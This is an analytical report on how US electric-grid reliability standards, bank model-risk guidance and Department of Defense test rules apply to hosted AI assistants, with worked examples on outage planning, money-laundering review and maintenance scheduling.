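No NERC standard sets the share of at-risk points in a network that an AI model must find before a company can use it in a control room. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation for Texas RE, one of NERC's regional bodies, Dziho trained a small model to predict which connection points in a 180-point test network were at risk of voltage problems. It was right in 38 of 45 test cases (84%) and found 16 of the 21 points that were really at risk (76%). Dziho built it for teaching and noted that its data covered only one snapshot of the network, with no equipment failures.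 If a company used such a model in a control room, an auditor couldn't fail it for choosing one that found 76% of the at-risk points over one that found 99%. If the company relied on the model and ran the network outside its limits, the violation would be exceeding the limits, regardless of the model's advice.

A grid company can decide for itself whether to use an adviser, so the vendor has less paperwork to supply but gets no official finding to show the next customer.

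### The 15-minute test

The CIP standards apply only to certain computers. A company works out which ones in roughly this order:

1. It lists its control centers, substations, power plants and other sites that matter to the high-voltage network.
2. At each site, it considers every programmable device, including its software and data. It asks whether the loss, degradation or misuse of the device would harm the network within 15 minutes of the moment when the device was needed or went wrong. If so, the device is a BES Cyber Asset (BES stands for bulk electric system).
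3. It disregards redundancy in the affected equipment. A second transformer that could take over doesn't exempt the computer that controls the first.
4. It groups these devices into systems and rates each system's impact as high, medium or low, mainly by the importance of the site. The control centers of the largest grid operators are high-impact.
5. It looks for other devices on the same protected network. Many of the same duties apply to them even if they would pass the 15-minute test harmlessly, because an attacker could use them to reach the rest.

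The company makes these decisions itself, and an auditor can challenge them. Two versions of the outage assistant in use (b) come out differently.

The first version is a planning aid on the office network. It reads requests for outages three weeks away and drafts a schedule, which planners check and enter by hand. If it stops working, the planners do the work themselves and nothing on the grid changes within 15 minutes, so it isn't a BES Cyber Asset and most of the CIP duties don't apply.

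A clash that the assistant missed could still contribute to a blackout three weeks later. The 15-minute test measures how soon harm would follow, and the company considers severity only for systems that have met that test. The operating standards offer some protection, because the study of the next day's operations should reveal that the network can't withstand another failure. But if the assistant dropped one of the outages from the schedule, and the engineers took their list of outages from it, the study would leave out that outage too.

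The second version reads live measurements and suggests what the operators should do next, such as returning a line to service or rerouting power. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the main Texas grid operator, describes similar machine-learning systems that give operators real-time recommendations so that they can decide faster at critical moments.

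A cautious company would probably treat even this version as a BES Cyber Asset, because the definition covers misuse as well as loss of the tool. An attacker who altered the advice could lead an operator to open the wrong line within a minute or two, unless another display exposed the error in time. A company might argue that the tool is out of scope because operators make the decisions and can work without it. That argument is good if the worst case is a blank screen, but weaker for misuse.

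| | Planning aid | Real-time adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Outage requests for the coming weeks | Live measurements and current outages |
| Earliest effect of a bad answer | Days or weeks later | Minutes later |
| BES Cyber Asset? | No | Probably |
| CIP duties | Few, unless it holds protected information or shares a protected network | Nearly all, at the level set by the control center |

A product can move from the first column to the second without a change to its software. A planner who normally asks about next month may start asking about this afternoon, and the operators may get used to having the answer. Utilities are also giving AI systems more to do. Utility Dive reported that Santee Cooper, the South Carolina utility that uses Google's forecasting tools, plans to have AI agents "execute multi-step processes autonomously". The utility declined to say which processes. The company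 would have to repeat the scope test whenever staff found a new use for the tool.

### Duties for a hosted model

If the real-time adviser is a BES Cyber Asset, it remains one even when it runs on the vendor's computers. A grid company that uses it in a high-impact control center would then have to show that the vendor's computers meet the standards too. The versions now in force are written for computers that the company can inspect and control.

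The configuration standard, CIP-010, requires a baseline for each system, which is a record of its operating system, commercial and custom software, open network ports and installed security patches. The company must authorize every change to the baseline and update the record within 30 days. At a high-impact site, it must also test a change before making it and look for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

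A vendor can retrain a model without altering any item the utility can see. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that such an update may change how a tool behaves without changing the baseline, and so never reach the utility's change management process. If the utility lists the model's version as part of the software, an update does change the baseline. But the utility then depends on the vendor to announce every update and to keep the old version running while the utility tests the new one.

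CIP-007 requires the company to check for new security patches at least every 35 days and decide which apply. Within another 35 days, it must install those patches or adopt a dated plan for reducing the risk in another way. A patch can therefore wait about 70 days, or longer under a plan. A vendor of hosted software usually patches its own servers without waiting for customers, which may be safer but leaves the grid company without the records an auditor would ask for. This duty covers only security patches, so CIP-007 would not require anyone to assess an update that made the model worse at reading dates. Regular patching is also hard to reconcile with aviation's preference for frozen versions.

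For remote access, CIP-005 requires encryption, more than one proof of identity and an intermediate computer between the outside user and the protected system. The company must be able to see when a vendor is connected and cut the connection. With a hosted adviser, this also cuts off the advice, so operators have to stay in practice at working without it. CIP-004 requires training and a background check covering seven years for people with access to the system. For a large hosting company, this could mean checking every administrator who can reach the servers, which also hold the work of thousands of other customers.

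CIP-013, which deals directly with suppliers, requires a grid company to have a plan for assessing the security risks of what it buys. The plan must address, among other things, whether the vendor will report security incidents, disclose known weaknesses and help confirm that software is genuine. It need not ask for notice of changes in the model's accuracy. The standard does not cover contract terms or the vendor's performance, so a grid company can comply even if the vendor refuses its requests. FERC wants tighter rules and approved a final rule on revising the supply-chain standards in September 2025.

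The duty to protect information is the one that could easily apply to the planning aid as well. The standards protect details that would help someone attack a BES Cyber System, such as network addresses paired with device names. An ordinary outage request may contain no such details, but a request to replace a firewall might. Since 2024, the standards have accommodated storing this information with cloud companies, provided that the grid company controls who can access it. One common method is for the grid company to encrypt the files and keep the key. This works for storage, but a language model has to process the text, so the vendor's computers must hold it unencrypted at some point. The grid company then needs other evidence that the vendor's staff can't see the text, that the vendor deletes it, and that it doesn't end up in training data.

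A company could avoid many of these problems by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers inside the protected network. It would then know which version it had and could test a new one before switching to it. This would cost much more, and not every vendor sells its model that way.

Sites rated low-impact have lighter duties, though FERC has been adding to them. In 2023, it approved two new requirements on vendors' remote access to low-impact systems (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). In March 2026, it approved a further version of the same standard to reduce the risk of compromise (FERC, Federal Register, 2026).

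### Virtual machines and the cloud

In March 2026, FERC approved a major revision of the CIP standards, but it doesn't settle how they apply to a hosted model. The older standards were written mostly for physical devices inside a fixed perimeter, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026). Many companies now use virtualization, in which several software versions of a computer share one physical machine and can move between machines. To accommodate this, FERC approved 11 revised standards, four new definitions and 18 revised ones in Order No. 919.

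The revision helps with part of the baseline problem. According to FERC, NERC broadened change management "beyond a baseline-only configuration" because a virtual system no longer belongs to a particular server. The new standards also emphasize security objectives more than specific controls. A company could use that freedom to include model updates in its change management process, but the standards don't require it to.

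A company still controls virtual machines in its own server room, while cloud services run on somebody else's computers. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment and software, asked FERC to address cloud deployment explicitly in the order. FERC replied that the subject was outside the proceeding. NERC has had a separate project on third-party cloud services since 2023.

The order also changes what happens when a system can't meet a requirement. At present, a company applies for an exception and explains what it will do instead. Under the new wording, "per system capability", the company decides for itself that the system can't comply, documents the reason and finds an equally effective alternative. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. A company might try the same argument for a closed model that it can't inspect, at least for the 15 or so requirements that contain the phrase.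 FERC worried that neither it nor NERC would know how often companies did this, so it told NERC to set clear criteria, collect reports from companies and report combined figures to FERC every year.

The order took effect on May 26, 2026, and the new standards become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months later, which is July 1, 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as April 1, 2028, which would be right if the 24 months ran from March 19, the day FERC issued the order. Companies can choose to comply early on one of three dates, the first of which fell in late November 2026.

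### Guidance written for AI

NERC's first substantial statement on AI in control rooms was a white paper on real-time operations, published in November 2024. The paper includes a survey of AI use in operations and stresses that the human operator makes the decision. It concentrates on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as forecasting demand. It does not cover supply-chain and cloud questions, which are the most pressing ones for a hosted general model. The paper is advisory and compliance is voluntary.

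Leaving the final decision to the operator is sensible, but an operator who has two minutes and no independent source of information may in practice accept whatever the screen recommends. A grid company would need to measure how often this happens, for example by planting wrong suggestions in simulator exercises and counting how many the operators accept. The NERC certificate that operators hold doesn't show how well they would do on such a test.

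Security agencies have gone further than NERC on language models. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published voluntary joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe way to fail. They explicitly include language models and AI agents, and warn against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. Under these principles, the real-time adviser could help an operator find the relevant procedure, but it shouldn't decide which customers to cut off.

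Regional enforcers would rather apply the rules they have. In the March 2026 presentation, Dziho reported that Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk, citing growing demand from data centers, security weaknesses, bad data, algorithm errors and misuse. The presentation recommends human review of AI recommendations and fitting AI into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks. Those frameworks would work reasonably well for security, but they contain no standard of accuracy.

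On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, as Walton reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). The commission regulates utilities that serve customers in the state, so its powers are separate from FERC's and NERC's. It ordered the utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies and procedures. Its definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system whose predictions or recommendations influence real environments, with no 15-minute limit, so the inventory would include the planning aid.

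The regulators named hallucinations, bias, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among their concerns, according to Utility Dive, and admitted that they didn't know how widely utilities used AI. They plan to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. A utility could do well in this policy review without showing how often its model is wrong.

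New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year, with the first filings due within 60 days, or by mid-November, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They must state the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The model type wouldn't show whether several utilities depend on the same base model unless the filings also name the vendor and version.

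## What do bank supervisors expect?

Large American banks already keep the kind of inventory that New York has ordered from its utilities. They list their models, who is responsible for each one and when it was last checked, as the guidance letter SR 11-7 asked them to. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued that letter in April 2011. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which is lighter and doesn't cover language models. But banks built their review teams and habits under SR 11-7, and a vendor's salespeople will still encounter both.

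The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments would lose value together and too few independent people questioned the results.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default from income and past payments is one example. The letter called for validation by people who had not built or used the model and had no stake in the outcome, and for monitoring as long as the bank used the model.

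Its best-known idea is effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the right incentives and enough competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has the wrong incentive. A statistician who has never seen a laundering case may lack the competence to review the assistant in use (c). An analyst whose memos nobody has to answer lacks influence. Aviation's independence rule requires only that someone other than the author check the work, while effective challenge also requires that the reviewer be able to force a change.

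### How SR 26-2 works

A bank first decides whether a tool is a model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new definition of a model is narrower than the old one. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

The bank then judges the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the output. A model that prices a $20 billion mortgage portfolio is material because of its exposure. A model that scores payments for signs of money laundering may affect little of the bank's own money, but the bank uses it to meet a legal duty, and the guidance generally treats models with that purpose as riskier. A model that predicts how much cash a branch's machines need is probably immaterial,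 so the bank may simply list it and watch for wider use.

A model's materiality and inherent risk determine how closely a bank should examine it. Inherent risk grows with the model's complexity, its assumptions and the flaws in its data. A bank that rates a model as highly material has to choose the tests itself, whereas an aircraft supplier whose software could cause a major failure gets a list of 62 objectives.

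Validation has three components:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, they may compare it with other models or use techniques that show which inputs drive its output.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare its output with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 30, so 320 defaults would suggest a faulty model or a change in the economy.
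- Ongoing monitoring: they keep checking as products, customers and markets change. When performance slips, the bank may adjust the output by hand, recalibrate the model or rebuild it.

Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank limits its use or monitors it closely. SR 26-2 also relaxes the earlier position on independence. The Federal Reserve says the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organization. The guidance still expects effective challenge from reviewers who are independent enough to stay objective.

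In the guidance, supervisors also ask banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models share data, assumptions or methods. An error in a house price index could distort a bank's mortgage pricing and its estimate of future losses at the same time. Building six of the bank's tools on one base model would create a similar dependence. But each bank reviews only its own models, so these reviews wouldn't reveal that ten banks had bought the same one.

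A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see its code, training data or method. Under SR 26-2, supervisors still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance as well as it can, and to have its own staff or an outside party validate the product. If the vendor customizes the model, the bank should document and justify the changes. Limited access shifts validation toward testing what the model does.

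The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance has little direct force, since the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank skipped validation and then missed a laundering scheme, its supervisor could act on the failure to report the scheme, but not solely because the bank departed from SR 26-2.

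### Outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to its footnote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI can take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as produce text.) A bank may therefore use a language model without following SR 26-2, but its existing risk management and governance practices should still guide its choice of controls.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. On July 9, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. The request does not appear to have come out since, so its questions remain unknown. CFPB's *Request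 for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence* describes a separate request from 2021, which sought views on governance, controls, the difficulties of adopting AI, and whether banks needed clearer rules.

By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI from their umbrella group, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

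On November 4, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners. The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for it. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it. It advises examiners to focus on the consequences of a failure and how much authority the bank has given the system, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos.

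The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the model risk component, some familiar principles may still help, but banks may adapt them to tools that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. The OCC says the framework sets no expectations for banks and they needn't assess themselves against it. Banks' lawyers will presumably still read it, since it shows what an examiner may ask.

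### The dispute over the lighter text

In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) called the old letter an effective foundation, even for AI, but argued that clarifying it would remove barriers to adoption. The main complaint was that reviewers had developed their procedures for statistical formulas with stable outputs, and that applying them rigidly to a language model could delay a useful tool without making it safer. If the tool would have caught more money laundering than tired staff do, the delay also lets more laundering go undetected.

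Smaller banks also complained about the guidance, which some had read as requiring them to validate every model annually. The OCC rejected that reading in 2025. Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman has since called for less demanding oversight of AI at smaller institutions, according to *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026).

The critics mostly accept that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly. The American Banker piece says it was sound regulatory thinking to stop applying SR 11-7 to them, but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. It argues that the gap is more serious when agents pass work to one another, because an early mistake can become the input to every later step and SR 26-2 doesn't settle who is responsible for the consequences. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley,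 2026) similarly argues that banks must still face the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The OCC and the FDIC have made it harder for examiners to criticize banks over process and documentation, so as to concentrate on material financial risks (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the regulators to scrap such limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

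That change probably matters more for language models than the footnote does. Weak model testing usually shows up as a process problem long before anyone can identify a loss. An examiner who has to wait for a material financial risk may not step in until money laundering has gone on for a year.

The exclusion also makes it harder for vendors to prepare evidence once for all their bank customers, because no federal document now sets out what to include. FINOS, an open-source software foundation for finance, points out that many other rules still bind banks' use of generative AI, but that SR 11-7 had given banks a single framework for defending a model.

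### The transaction-review assistant

SR 26-2 divides the chain of tools in use (c), the review of suspicious transactions, in an odd way:

| Part of the chain | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule that flags several cash deposits just under $10,000 | No, because it is a deterministic rule |
| A statistical score of how unusual a payment is for this customer | Yes |
| The language model that reads the file and recommends what to do | No, because it is generative AI |

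The guidance therefore covers the score but not the hardest part to check, which uses that score. SR 26-2 also replaced a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, but has no section on those models.

A bank's duties under anti-money-laundering rules still apply when a language model reads the file. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, covers the whole chain and requires a bank to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit of its program. Under the accompanying rules, a bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity after it detects the facts that call for a report. New York also requires the banks it licenses to test their transaction monitoring before and after they introduce it, and to have the board or a senior officer certify compliance every year.

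A careful bank would probably treat the assistant as highly material and apply most of the old method voluntarily. Outcomes analysis is the difficult part, because a bank that closes a file on a launderer may never find out it was wrong, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted. The bank can compare the model's judgments with those of experienced investigators, but they may miss the same things.

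If a person had to approve every recommendation, a bank with 10,000 files a day would need more than 100 full-time reviewers at five minutes per file, and it presumably bought the assistant to avoid hiring them. The bank is more likely to have people recheck a sample. Suppose the model recommends closing 9,000 files a day and reviewers recheck 200 of them at random. If the model wrongly closes five files a day that fit one laundering pattern, the sample will include one of these files about every nine working days. The first will look like an isolated mistake. Reviewers would need more than five weeks, on average, to see three, and might still miss the connection if different people had handled them.

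A set of test files finds this kind of failure faster. Investigators could write 20 files for each of 50 known laundering methods and run all 1,000 before launch and after every update. If the model missed one method entirely, it would mark all 20 files for that method for closure on the first day. The test wouldn't cover methods nobody had thought of, so the bank would need both checks, along with whatever it learned from the police and other banks.

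Both checks depend on records. In October 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network said that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. A bank that stopped keeping reasons for closed files would save time but lose the records it needs to find out why the model closed them.

For effective challenge, the bank would need reviewers who understand both money laundering and language models, don't benefit from the savings, and can stop the launch. They would also need the power to delay a vendor's scheduled update, not just to recommend more testing.

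### What the bank would ask of the vendor

The 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which is still in place, covers the bank's dealings with the vendor through planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Supervisors expect the closest oversight where a vendor supports a critical activity, meaning one whose failure could expose the bank to significant risk or seriously affect its customers. Reviewing suspicious transactions would almost certainly count as critical.

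For the assistant, the bank's requests might include:

- a fixed version of the model, with notice before any change and enough time to rerun the 1,000 test files;
- error rates on long financial documents, including misread dates and amounts, instead of scores on general benchmarks;
- a description of the training data and its sources;
- limits on who at the vendor can see customer files, and a ban on training with them;
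- prompt notice of security incidents and outages;
- the names of any other companies whose models or computers the service depends on;
- help with moving to another supplier, and enough warning to do so.

The law restricts disclosure of suspicious activity reports. If the model reads earlier reports on the same customer, the contract therefore has to control access to them as well as to ordinary account data.

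An industry council has proposed a kind of nutrition label for the data in AI models, and the idea is starting to catch on, according to *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026). The label could save banks from sending every vendor a different questionnaire. But if a base model was trained on a large part of the public internet, banks would learn little from the label about whether the model can recognize a shell company.

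The vendor may refuse some of these requests, and the bank bears most of the cost if something goes wrong. American Banker reports that vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a bank that pays $3 million a year could recover at most $3 million. By comparison, TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering.

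On September 11, 2026, the agencies proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a shorter text. Like SR 26-2, it would be non-binding. The proposal would drop the category of critical activities and focus instead on how likely and how large the harm from a relationship could be, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment", and banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf. Banks could also join a consortium to manage supplier risk or consider the work of outside auditors, which would let them share some evidence about a vendor. Comments are due by December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

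### When supervisors examine the supplier

The Bank Service Company Act already lets US supervisors examine companies that perform certain services for banks. They use it mainly for core providers, which run the systems that record accounts and payments. In September, supervisors complained that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and disrupt the banks' due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). The Act could arguably cover a hosted language model that processes a bank's files, but it doesn't require supervisors to examine one.

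The American Bankers Association has asked regulators to examine a wider range of suppliers and to support common standards for due diligence, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). One examination of a large vendor could replace part of the work that hundreds of banks now do separately, each with less power than a regulator to demand answers.

The European Union goes further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for computing services. The European supervisory authorities use these registers to find the suppliers on which the sector most depends, which an inventory of model types would not show. In November 2025, the authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, naming 19 companies. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle,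 SAP and Bloomberg, but no company whose main business is training language models. A bank that rents a model through one of the listed clouds therefore has a supplier under direct oversight, but it may not if it buys the same model from the developer.

A European overseer can demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined up to €1 million a day. The supplier may decline a recommendation if it gives reasons, but as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

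Britain's critical third parties regime took effect on January 1, 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then set rules for the supplier and require it to report incidents and test how it would cope with severe disruption. The Treasury had designated nobody by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

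Both regimes focus on whether a service is secure and stays available. An overseer could confirm that a vendor restores its service within two hours of a failure and reports every break-in promptly, without learning whether the model recognizes a laundering scheme. The bank would therefore still have to run its 1,000 test files in London or Frankfurt, as it would in New York.

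## What does military testing require?

Military testers try to find out how well a system works before troops depend on it, whereas a bank may never learn whether its model closed the right files. The Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration now calls the Department of War, sets out the general procedure in DoD Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

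### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design. The contractor tests its own product, and government test teams working with the program manager measure its performance, look for faults and report the risks. For some of the largest programs, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must approve the test strategy. For the maintenance planner in use (d), testers might give the assistant 1,000 old work orders and count how many part numbers it misreads.

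Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of the service, so the program manager who wants a system fielded doesn't control the people who judge it. The agency tests equipment like what units will receive, under realistic combat conditions and with typical military users. At the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation chooses programs for an oversight list and reports on them independently.

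Operational testers can count results from a developmental test if the test was realistic enough and the results go through a formal scoring process. They must review results they have already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected them. A vendor that updated its base model every few months could therefore repeatedly invalidate results the testers had accepted.

### Can the unit do its mission?

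Operational effectiveness is how well "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. Operational suitability is how well the unit can keep the system working in the field, which depends on factors such as reliability, maintenance, training, staffing and safety. Survivability is the ability of the system and its users to withstand an attack, including a cyberattack, and resume the mission. For weapons, testers also assess lethality.

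Suppose a battalion with 60 vehicles needs 50 of them for an operation in two weeks. Testers could give one maintenance unit the assistant, let a similar unit keep its current method, and give both the same faults, staff and parts shortages. If the first unit has 53 vehicles ready and the second has 48, the assistant has probably helped, provided the first unit didn't reach 53 by postponing inspections that were due.

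The testers might assess suitability by measuring how long a clerk needs to learn the assistant and observing what the unit does when it loses its connection to the vendor's computers. They could assess survivability by adding false entries to the maintenance records, as an enemy might, and timing how long the unit takes to notice and go back to planning by hand.

Military testers check whether a unit can do its mission, while aviation reviewers mostly look for design errors in an item. An assistant that never misread a part number would still fail the military test if clerks took so long to enter the data that every schedule came out a day late. Mechanics compare the part in their hands with the order, so an assistant that misread one number in 200 might pass.

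Operational tests, however, are weak evidence about rare failures. If the assistant postponed 3,000 inspections during a test and none of the postponements was dangerous, testers could be about 95% confident only that fewer than one in 1,000 postponements would be dangerous. A fleet that postponed 100,000 inspections a year could still have up to 100 dangerous postponements. Military programs also need safety certifications, which would have to supply much of the missing evidence about failures that could kill a crew.

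### Data that the developer never sees

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on the same day as the instruction, December 9, 2024, and adapts the procedure to AI. It concentrates on supervised learning and requires a plan for four sets of data. For a small model that predicts which gearboxes will fail, they might look like this:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it | Example |
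|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers, with access for testers | 40,000 past inspections and their results |
| Validation | Check the learning and adjust settings | Developers, with access for testers | 5,000 more inspections from the same fleet |
| Shared test | Measure the finished model consistently | Developers and testers | Another 5,000 inspections |
| Independent test | Judge performance in realistic use | Testers, but never developers | 2,000 new cases, some from deserts and some with wrong entries |

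Testers withhold the last set because developers who know the questions can tune a model to them, even unintentionally. If the gearbox model were right in 95% of the shared cases but only 78% of the withheld ones, it might have learned peculiarities of the old records. Some of the drop could come from the harder conditions, so testers would need to score the familiar and unfamiliar cases separately. The manual calls for the withheld set to grow over time. The program manager and the testers also establish a trusted agent to help maintain the test data.

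This arrangement is harder to apply to a base model. The withheld cases must not overlap with the training data, which is hard to confirm when the vendor trained the model on a large part of the public internet. Testing a hosted model also means sending the withheld cases to the vendor's computers, so the testers would need either a copy of the model on government computers or the same evidence about how the vendor handles data that a grid company needs.

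### From the model to the people using it

Testers have to examine the model by itself, but they can choose among the methods the manual lists, such as measuring its accuracy and bias or tracking how it behaves under attack. They also have to allow for chance in training, which can produce a different model each time from the same data.

When testing the model inside the complete system, testers must examine how it interacts with other components and with its users, and what happens when it makes a mistake. They must also consider whether compressing the model or converting it for a different computer has changed its performance. Survivability tests must include attempts to corrupt the model's data, cause errors with altered inputs and extract information from the model.

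Much of the evaluation measures how people work with the system. Testers assess whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. For the maintenance planner, testers could plant 20 dangerous postponements in a week of schedules and count how many the maintenance sergeants catch. If they caught 19 at the start of a shift and 11 at the end, the planner might need a different display, or the unit might need a second reviewer at night.

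Testing continues after the system is fielded. The program's plan must include criteria for retesting, such as a new data feed or a change in the threat. Testers must support monitoring of the fielded system, which can include automatic alerts, a way to disengage the AI, and a return to an earlier version if performance declines. They must also make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs that can make an unchanged model less accurate.

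### Generative AI is outside the manual

The Department of Defense excluded reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" from the December 2024 manual, and promised to update it when test procedures for them matured. The maintenance planner is excluded on both of the first two grounds, because a language model is generative and vendors usually train it partly by reinforcement learning. The department still tells test planners in the manual to allow for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. A program manager should check for a newer edition before relying on the exclusion.

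The maintenance planner is still subject to operational testing, because Instruction 5000.98 covers systems and services that the department buys through its formal acquisition system, whatever technology they contain. Testers would have to judge whether a maintenance unit could do its mission with the assistant, but they would have to work out their own methods for testing the AI, much as a bank must for a language model that SR 26-2 doesn't cover.

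Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 offer advice on developmental testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, published in February, describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later releases. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September, covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It excludes business systems and decision aids that only advise people.

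| Document | Does it cover a language model that plans maintenance? |
|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.98 | Yes, if the department buys it through the formal acquisition system |
| Manual 5000.101 | No, because it is generative AI |
| February 2025 guidebook | Partly, through its general advice on machine learning |
| September 2025 guidebook | No, because the planner doesn't act physically |

The February guidebook explains why average performance can be misleading. A conventional test plan samples well-spaced conditions and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. If a truck's brakes work at 20 and 40 miles per hour, they will probably work at 30. But a machine-learning model may do well in two similar cases and fail in one between them, so testers also have to search for its worst behavior, using each result to choose the next test. With generative AI, they may also have to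 test which other tasks it can do reliably, since people will use it for more than the task it was bought for, and a clerk may well ask a scheduling assistant how tightly to fasten a bolt.

### Models that belong to somebody else

Under the manual, testers work with the program manager to seek contract terms that give them access to the training data, the training methods and the model's parameters. A general AI vendor may consider all three trade secrets.

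In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense treats access as something to negotiate before signing a contract. Testers should tell the program manager how much time and money particular information would save, and in some cases the department could invite bids with different levels of disclosure. Suppose one vendor offers an open model for $10 million that needs $2 million of testing, and another offers a closed model for $8 million that needs $5 million. The closed model has the lower bid but would cost $1 million more overall.

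The department has less bargaining power with a vendor whose base model already has millions of other customers. Such a vendor might prefer to lose the sale rather than hand over its training data, while one that built a product only for the army might hand over the data to win the contract.

The September guidebook recommends assurance cases, partly to evaluate opaque or proprietary components that testers cannot inspect. Testers would also record possible objections to each claim and the answers to them. The Department of Defense acknowledges that these cases take time and resources, can become intricate, and make it hard to calculate overall confidence. It also recommends continuous testing of opaque components, but admits that current policy does not always support it.

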